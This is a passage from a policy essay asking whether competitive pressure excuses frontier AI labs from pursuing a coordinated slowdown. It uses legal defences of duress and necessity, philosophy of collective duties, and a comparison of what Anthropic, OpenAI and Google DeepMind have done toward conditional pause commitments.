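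Dearnaley defends Anthropic, arguing that moving researchers to safety work is a real sacrifice and that a company which believes it is safer than its rivals should not fall behind them. Lifland would have preferred a pause but sees the 14 days as useful practice for longer waits. These defences justify the steps as better than nothing, but they don't show that this is the longest Anthropic could wait. A company that can postpone a training run by six weeks could probably wait longer than 14 days.

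Rivals may also doubt that the delay slowed Anthropic down. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, suspects that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. The Soviet halt of March 1958 raised the same doubt. A third commenter replied that an insider would probably reveal a sham delay. It would be better if METR's team at Anthropic publicly confirmed what the company had planned to train in November and what it did instead.

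No rival had publicly matched either step by early December. OpenAI published its own proposals for limits within hours of Amodei's essay, and Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that it had echoed the call for guardrails. But it did not announce a waiting period or postpone a training run in reply. In September, on the same day that Anthropic made its offer on evaluators, Altman promised to match it, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. The access OpenAI later gave was narrower.

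By Osgood's standards, the waiting period is the better opening move. Anthropic announced it in advance, will repeat it with every new frontier model, and can let evaluators check it from the company's records. Its main weakness is that it gives rivals no particular reason to reply. Amodei has said the wait could grow over time (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic could make that growth depend on what others do: "We will wait 14 days whatever happens, 30 days once one developer on the attached list has adopted the same rule, and 60 days once three have. Evaluators at each company will confirm every wait." OpenAI could then add 16 days to Anthropic's wait by adopting the rule itself. Anthropic would lose little if nobody replied, and rivals would find a refusal much harder to explain than their current silence.

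## Whether these designs give developers a way out, and what may then be asked of them

The usual reason developers give for carrying on is that no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone, as Axios summed it up in July. The case against that excuse starts from the escape condition:

1. Competitive pressure excuses a developer only if it has no reasonable way out of the race.
2. Workable designs for a mutual slowdown exist.
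3. A developer can take steps to bring one of them about, at a cost it can reasonably bear.
4. Until it has taken those steps, it therefore can't plead that it had no way out.

The conclusion doesn't require any developer to stop alone, and it doesn't promise that the steps will work.

It also applies only to a developer that blames competitive pressure. Amodei gives other reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits will be great, and careful developers can build it safely. If he is right about all three, Anthropic needs no excuse for building AI. But Anthropic does blame competitive pressure for its speed, since it wants the law to require a longer wait between models than it will adopt without its rivals. In September Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for vital safety work without losing their commercial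 advantage. On that view, the other companies are the main reason Anthropic does not slow down.

### What courts expect of people who say they had no choice

In *United States v. Bailey* (1980), four men who had escaped from a Washington jail blamed threats and conditions inside. They claimed duress, which covers people who break the law because somebody threatens them, and necessity, which covers people who break it to avoid a greater evil. The U.S. Supreme Court held that both defences fail if there was "a reasonable, legal alternative to violating the law", and cited a California decision that a prisoner must first try official channels. It also required escapees to show that they had made a genuine effort to return to custody once the pressure ended, which these four had not shown.

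In *R v Hasan* (2005), a House of Lords case, Hasan had worked as a driver and minder for a woman who ran an escort agency. He said that her boyfriend, who had boasted of several murders, had threatened to harm him and his family unless he burgled a house. The trial judge told the jury to convict if Hasan could have avoided the burglary without harm to his family, or if he had voluntarily put himself in a position where he knew such threats were likely. The jury convicted him, the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, and the Lords restored it, according to e-lawresources.

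The Crown Prosecution Service's *Defences* (2018), official guidance for English prosecutors, says that under the case there is now little doubt that a defendant could have avoided the crime, for instance by going to the police, unless he reasonably expected the threat to be carried out almost immediately. In a later case, a defendant lost the defence because he could have gone to the police at any time in two and a half years.

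If the same standards applied to an AI developer, it would have to look for a lawful alternative, try official channels while there was time, and stop once the pressure ended. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that new frontier models appear about every four months on average, so a developer usually has time to publish an offer or write to the Justice Department. *Bailey* helps developers because it counts only legal alternatives, which excludes signing a pause that antitrust law forbids. A developer could still legally ask for permission to sign one, so that alternative would count.

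The English defence of duress does not fit a company's situation well. It requires a threat of death or serious injury, which is far more severe than losing customers. The threat must also direct the person to commit the crime. The guidance describes a man who robbed building societies to repay a violent loan shark and could not plead duress, because the loan shark had demanded money but never told him to rob anybody. Similarly, no rival tells Anthropic to train a larger model. Applied strictly, the law of duress would give developers no excuse, so it would be unfair to impose its demands on them without also offering the excuse.

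The defence of necessity is closer to careful developers' argument that a careless rival's AI might kill people if they fall behind. But in English law, a person who pleads necessity must have done no more than was reasonably necessary, and the harm they caused must not be out of proportion to the harm they avoided. A developer that accepted this standard would have to defend its speed as well as its decision to take part.

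A company also differs from a frightened person in that its managers are mostly protecting money and influence, and its employees can leave. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). The rule against exposing oneself to threats applies to some extent here. Anthropic's founders planned to influence the industry by competing in it, so the pressure can't have surprised them. But English courts made that rule to discourage people from joining criminals, and founding an AI company is lawful.

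The most important difference is that the police could have stopped the man who threatened Hasan without that man's consent. Nobody can yet stop all of a developer's rivals without their consent, so the developer has a way out of the race only if its rivals take it too. Each developer also adds to the pressure on the others. Courts have said little about groups whose members all plead duress and blame one another for it, but philosophers have written about similar cases.

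### Whether one company's unwillingness excuses another

Robert Goodin's *Excused by the unwillingness of others?* (2012) starts from the point that nobody escapes a duty merely by being unwilling to do it. Goodin argues that when a joint task fails because some people won't do their part, their unwillingness excuses anyone who was genuinely willing to take part if the others did. But when everyone is unwilling, they can't all use one another as an excuse.

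Suppose there are only two labs. If A would pause alongside B, but B would race whatever A did, A has an excuse for not pausing and B doesn't. If both would race whatever the other did, neither has an excuse, although each can truthfully say that the other would not have stopped. So a developer in the assurance game can have Goodin's excuse, but one in the prisoner's dilemma can't.

Goodin's principle is less helpful when both labs would pause together but neither believes that the other would. Both are willing, so there is no unwillingness that could excuse either of them. Some of the leading labs may well be in this position. The obvious thing to ask of them is that they try to find out whether the others are willing.

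In *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, Holly Lawford-Smith (2012) works out what each member of a group owes when the group has a duty. Her example is a furniture removal company whose four workers drop a piano on a child. Lifting the piano takes all four. One of them, Kewa, can't have a duty to lift it alone, because he isn't able to. He has a duty to take his share of the weight unless he reasonably believes that at least one of the others won't.

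Under Lawford-Smith's wording, Kewa must lift unless he has good evidence that somebody will refuse, so doubt alone doesn't excuse him. If he had to lift only when he believed the others would, he could escape the duty by stubbornly refusing to believe it, even while they stood waiting at their corners. A lab that has never put a complete offer to its rivals has only weak evidence about how they would answer.

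However, the rule excuses labs fairly easily when there are many of them. If five rivals decide independently and each is 80 percent likely to join a pause, the chance that all five join is only 33 percent. A lab could then reasonably believe that at least one would refuse, even though each rival would probably accept. Lawford-Smith reduces this problem by counting persuasion and coordination as part of a member's share. She also makes the share depend on capacity, so a leading lab would owe more effort than a small one.

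She treats tasks differently when every contribution does some good by itself. Each member should then contribute regardless of what the others do. If each push at the piano eased the child's pain a little, Kewa should push even after the others had run away. Better security, outside evaluators and published safety research also do some good even if only one developer adopts them, whereas a pause that one holdout can ruin is like lifting the piano. A developer can therefore be obliged to adopt these safety measures unconditionally, but obliged to pause only if others join.

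Lawford-Smith also considers workers who agree that none will lift. Each then has excellent evidence that the others won't, so none has to try, but all are to blame for the agreement. AI companies have made no such agreement, but when the head of a leading lab says publicly that a pause is infeasible, every rival gains some evidence that this lab won't join one, which makes a pause a little less feasible.

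#### Whether the labs are able to pause

Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so the labs can have a duty to pause together only if they are able to. Lawford-Smith thinks a group can do something only if each of its members can do their part. Her example is the German army under Hitler, which had the weapons for a coup. Any soldier who began to plan one, however, would soon have confided in an informer and been killed. Since the soldiers could not in practice do their parts, the army could not overthrow him.

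The American labs are in a much better position. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for a time in September, and Anthropic has postponed a training run, so each can pause and survive. They can also discuss pausing in public. The closest equivalent to the soldiers' danger is an antitrust suit, which could cost the labs a great deal, but they can reduce that risk by asking for permission first. Chinese labs may be less free to make such offers, and their options depend heavily on their government.

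The piano movers already belong to a company, but the AI labs are more like strangers passing on the stairs. *What 'We'?* (Lawford-Smith, 2015) argues that it is a mistake to say that uncoordinated people have an obligation as a group. Saying "the AI industry ought to pause" is the same mistake, because the industry has no way to decide anything as a group.

Stephanie Collins suggests a way around the problem in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013). She argues that only an agent can have a duty to act, and that a group is an agent only if it has enough structure. When a good outcome needs a group that doesn't exist yet, each individual has a duty to take steps towards forming one, and the group acquires the duty to act once it exists. Applied to AI, this would mean that each lab should help to create a body that has members, a text and a judge, and that can decide on a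 pause.

Lawford-Smith points out a difficulty with such duties, which is that people can only form a group together. If each person has to help form it only when the others will too, the same problem arises one step earlier, and this could repeat indefinitely. She leaves open whether the duty to form a group depends on beliefs about others in this way.

The register of conditional promises described earlier seems to solve the problem in practice. A lab can publish its condition without waiting for anybody, and the removal procedure protects it if nobody follows. It therefore can't cite its rivals' silence as a reason for not taking the first step.

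Woodard (2003) goes further, arguing in *Group-Based Reasons for Action* that there can be a reason to play one's part in a worthwhile group action even when the others are unwilling to play theirs. That gives some support to people who want labs to stop unilaterally. But a lab that expects a more dangerous rival to take its place also has a strong reason to continue, which could outweigh the reason to stop.

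### How available each design is

A developer willing to slow down with others still needs a mechanism to join. Such a mechanism may exist only on paper, may have been tested, may be open for developers to sign, or may already have enough willing signers to take effect. The table shows which stage each of the main mechanisms had reached as of early December 2026.

| Device | How available it is | Reason |
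|---|---|---|
| Register of conditional promises | On paper | Nobody keeps one for AI labs |
| Coordinated pausing after a failed test | On paper | No group of labs has tried it, and "similar" models still lack a definition |
| Perplexity limit | On paper | OpenAI and Anthropic have measured loss, but no limit or judge exists |
| Compute cap | On paper | Developers can calculate training compute, but no agreement lets inspectors check it |
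| Assurance contract | Tested elsewhere | The evidence comes from students and donors |
| Treaty with an entry threshold | Tested elsewhere | It has worked for other problems, but governments have opened no AI pause treaty for signature |
| If-then commitment | Tested by single labs | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and no common version exists |
| Embedded evaluators | Tested at two labs | They have begun work, but no pause has yet depended on them |

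None of these designs is open for signature as a mutual slowdown, so none can have enough signers. The July employee statement and the White House accord have signatures, but neither obliges anyone to slow down. The claim that "workable designs exist" is therefore false if it means that a developer could leave the race today by signing one.

The claim is more plausible if it means that some designs are good enough to propose to rivals. A pledge that is only on paper mostly needs a final text, a list of developers, a closing date and someone to act as judge. Any leading lab could have its lawyers draft these and ask an auditor to keep the register. A developer can't reasonably complain that there is nothing to sign if it could have written the document itself. Finding enough signers is different, because no lab can make its rivals sign.

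The weak evidence also matters, because a mechanism that has worked with students might fail with companies. But the escape condition doesn't require that a way out be certain to work. A developer that claims it had no way out should at least have tried one of these designs, provided that trying it was safe.

This makes the decision depend mainly on cost. In the earlier five-lab example, a successful joint pause was worth $3 billion to each lab. Suppose that writing and publishing a complete offer costs one lab $2 million in staff and legal time and, very pessimistically, that the offer alone carries a 1 percent risk of the $1.8 billion antitrust bill calculated earlier. The expected cost is then $20 million. The offer pays for itself if it raises the chance of a joint pause by about two-thirds of a percentage point, even without counting any benefit to the other labs or the public.

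### Six demands, from cheapest to dearest

Six demands follow from the designs. The table lists them roughly from least to most burdensome, and the later ones also tend to depend more on other people.

| Demand | Cost to the developer | What it needs from others | Due even if the slowdown may fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a precise condition | Staff and legal time | Nothing | Yes |
| Seek legal clearance | Fees, and showing officials the plan | An answer from the agencies | Yes |
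| Support an enabling law | Lobbying and political goodwill | A vote in Congress | Yes |
| Admit verifiers | Staff time, leaks, embarrassing findings | Competent evaluators | Yes |
| Sign an open pledge | Little until it takes effect | A text, and later other signers | Yes, with legal protection |
| Stop when the condition is met | Months of work and revenue | Enough rivals that are bound too | No, only once the others are bound |

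A precise condition specifies the parties, the act, the evidence, the date and the judge. It is the best available evidence of the genuine willingness that Goodin's excuse requires, because outsiders can see exactly what would make the developer stop. The promise could still be insincere, but breaking it would be much harder to explain than breaking a vague one. AI Lab Watch also argues that announcing a good action helps get other labs to take it.

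Clearance and an enabling law come next because the antitrust risk is the developers' best reason for not signing anything. A lab that cites this risk should be trying to remove it. Even a business review letter, which gives only limited protection, would show which terms raise antitrust problems. Felstead wants any protection to be narrow, with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. A developer that asked for much more than a safety pause needs would give officials good reason to refuse.

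Verifiers do some good even if no rival ever slows down, because they may find a problem the company has missed. In Lawford-Smith's terms, verification is a push at the piano, so a company owes it whatever other labs do. But the evaluators must be able to afford to stay independent. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the company employees they work beside, Karpf expects them to end up applying for jobs at the company. If the company's own funders pay them equally well, they aren't independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's work as Enron's accountants. Paying evaluators from a common fund that all the labs had to contribute to would reduce the problem.

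Developers should sign once there is a text that protects them. A lab could start with this one: "We have signed the attached pledge. It binds us from the day when at least two other listed developers have signed and a federal statute permits the agreement. We will apply for a business review letter by 1 February and publish the reply." The legal condition should make signing much safer, though lawyers would have to check it. But a lab might also sign in the hope that Congress never acts and the pledge never binds it. The promise to apply by a fixed date makes that a little harder, as would a record of which bills the company had lobbied for.

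A lab's duty to stop begins only once enough rivals are bound, because by then most of the pressure that excused the lab for continuing is gone. The lab must then make a genuine effort to stop, just as the escaped prisoners had to make a genuine effort to return once the danger in the jail had passed. A lab no longer has an excuse if it waits for perfect proof that every rival has stopped, or adds a new condition.

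### The case for the developers

A developer could fairly object that it is being asked to spend effort on something that will probably fail. No group of competing AI labs has tested any of these designs. A signed agreement might cost it billions of dollars in court. The Chinese labs are missing, and Goldstein thinks a global pause cannot be achieved without Beijing, which he considers unlikely to take part. Anthropic itself has said that inspection systems for other dangerous technologies took decades to build, and that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

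Failure could also do harm. Executives who spend a year negotiating have less time to make their own models safe. Investors may take a conditional offer as a sign that the company will fall behind, and customers may leave before any pause begins. If the most careful labs slow down while others don't, the people who worry least about the danger will make the important decisions. Governments might put off writing laws because the industry seems to be dealing with the problem itself. On this view, a responsible company should stay in the lead, do good safety research and wait for the state to act.

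This is a strong case against stopping alone, and it may be decisive for a lab with a short lead. It is a much weaker case against publishing a conditional offer to pause, which doesn't affect the lab's training, staff or customers. A lab has reason to ask for clearance if it faces legal risk, and to write a participation condition that names any missing partners. Domestic efforts could also start without China. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation may have to come before an international agreement, although the group's favoured plan puts the agreement first.

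The shortage of time is a harder objection to answer. If AI will become uncontrollable in six months, and clearance, inspectors and signatures would take a year, then a duty to bring about that agreement would be impossible to fulfill. The developer would have to settle for something faster, such as a shared waiting period that evaluators already on site could check. But nobody knows that there are only six months, and a company that expected so little time would have even more reason to publish its offer this week. It also can't use a shortage of time as an excuse if it helped cause that shortage by waiting.

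The worry about lost influence is weaker than it seems, because the offer takes effect only if rivals accept the same limit. A developer might still lose some ground to labs outside the agreement, unless its condition names them. Goldstein has doubts, but he prefers a collective effort that is unlikely to succeed to passivity, which he sees as the only alternative.

The developers' case does show that a lab must be able to regain the excuse of competitive pressure by taking these steps. Suppose a lab has published a complete condition, admitted evaluators, asked for clearance and backed the law, and its rivals have refused. It has then tried the reasonable ways out, and blaming it for the lack of a joint pause would be unfair. But the excuse covers only the speed that competition forces on the lab. If the lab could wait 30 days between models without losing its place but waits only 14, competitive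 pressure doesn't explain the 16-day difference.

### What three developers have done

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published detailed proposals for regulating frontier AI over about five weeks in June and July, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). They had therefore accepted in writing that frontier AI needs outside limits. The table compares the six demands with what each company had done by early December.

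| Demand | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a precise condition | Partly: the parties are vague and the other items blank | No: common limits, without a number or a judge | No: a proposal for regulation |
| Seek legal clearance | Partly: a public request for a narrow waiver | Little: Altman said OpenAI could begin without one | No public request |
| Support an enabling law | Yes, though mainly to regulate each developer | Mixed | Yes, in outline |
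| Admit verifiers | Yes, but it can revoke their access | Partly, with narrower access | No announcement of similar access |
| Sign an open pledge | None exists | None exists | None exists |
| Stop when the condition is met | Not yet due | Not yet due | Not yet due |

Anthropic has done the most. It let evaluators in before its rivals and has slowed some of its own work. Felstead reports that in June it also promised to spend the following months organising talks with policymakers, researchers and other AI companies about better options for coordination. Collins's duty would require this kind of step. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for a law requiring developers to publish regular risk reports and hire at least one independent evaluator, and Amodei's November principles add a legal speed limit.

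Yet Anthropic has not taken the easiest step on the list. Six months after the June essay, it still hadn't written down which companies would have to do what, and by when, for it to slow down further, though it has the staff to do this in a few weeks. Its best defence is that it no longer wants a pause, which would justify the omission rather than excuse it. It can't use that defence for the longer waiting period, because Amodei wants every company to adopt that period. Karpf suspects that the company will change its proposals whenever they get in its way, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market debut. Anthropic could most easily prove Karpf wrong by making a complete offer.

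OpenAI's statements are at least as strong as Anthropic's. Pachocki wrote in September that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki wanted voluntary safety commitments to become compulsory, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. Mink thought the plan lacked specifics.

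The company's political record suggests otherwise. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported in April that Brockman had been the biggest donor to Leading the Future, which lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry. Brockman may have changed his mind by November, when he called for limits himself, and a person can oppose one kind of regulation while supporting another. But a company that gives the lack of a binding law as its reason for not slowing down should be able to show that its leaders are now funding campaigns to pass one. Altman has also said that OpenAI needn't wait for an antitrust exemption, which makes it harder for the company to blame antitrust law if it doesn't take steps it could take by itself.

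Google DeepMind is the hardest of the three to judge, because it has said less about what it would do itself. In July its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published a proposal for regulation that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, both praised. This suggests that competitors would seriously consider a draft pledge if Hassabis circulated one. Google also earns money from other large businesses, so it could probably afford a joint pause more easily than a company that sells little besides AI. On Lawford-Smith's view that a share depends on capacity, that is a reason to ask more of Google. By early December, it had offered its rivals less than either of the other two had.
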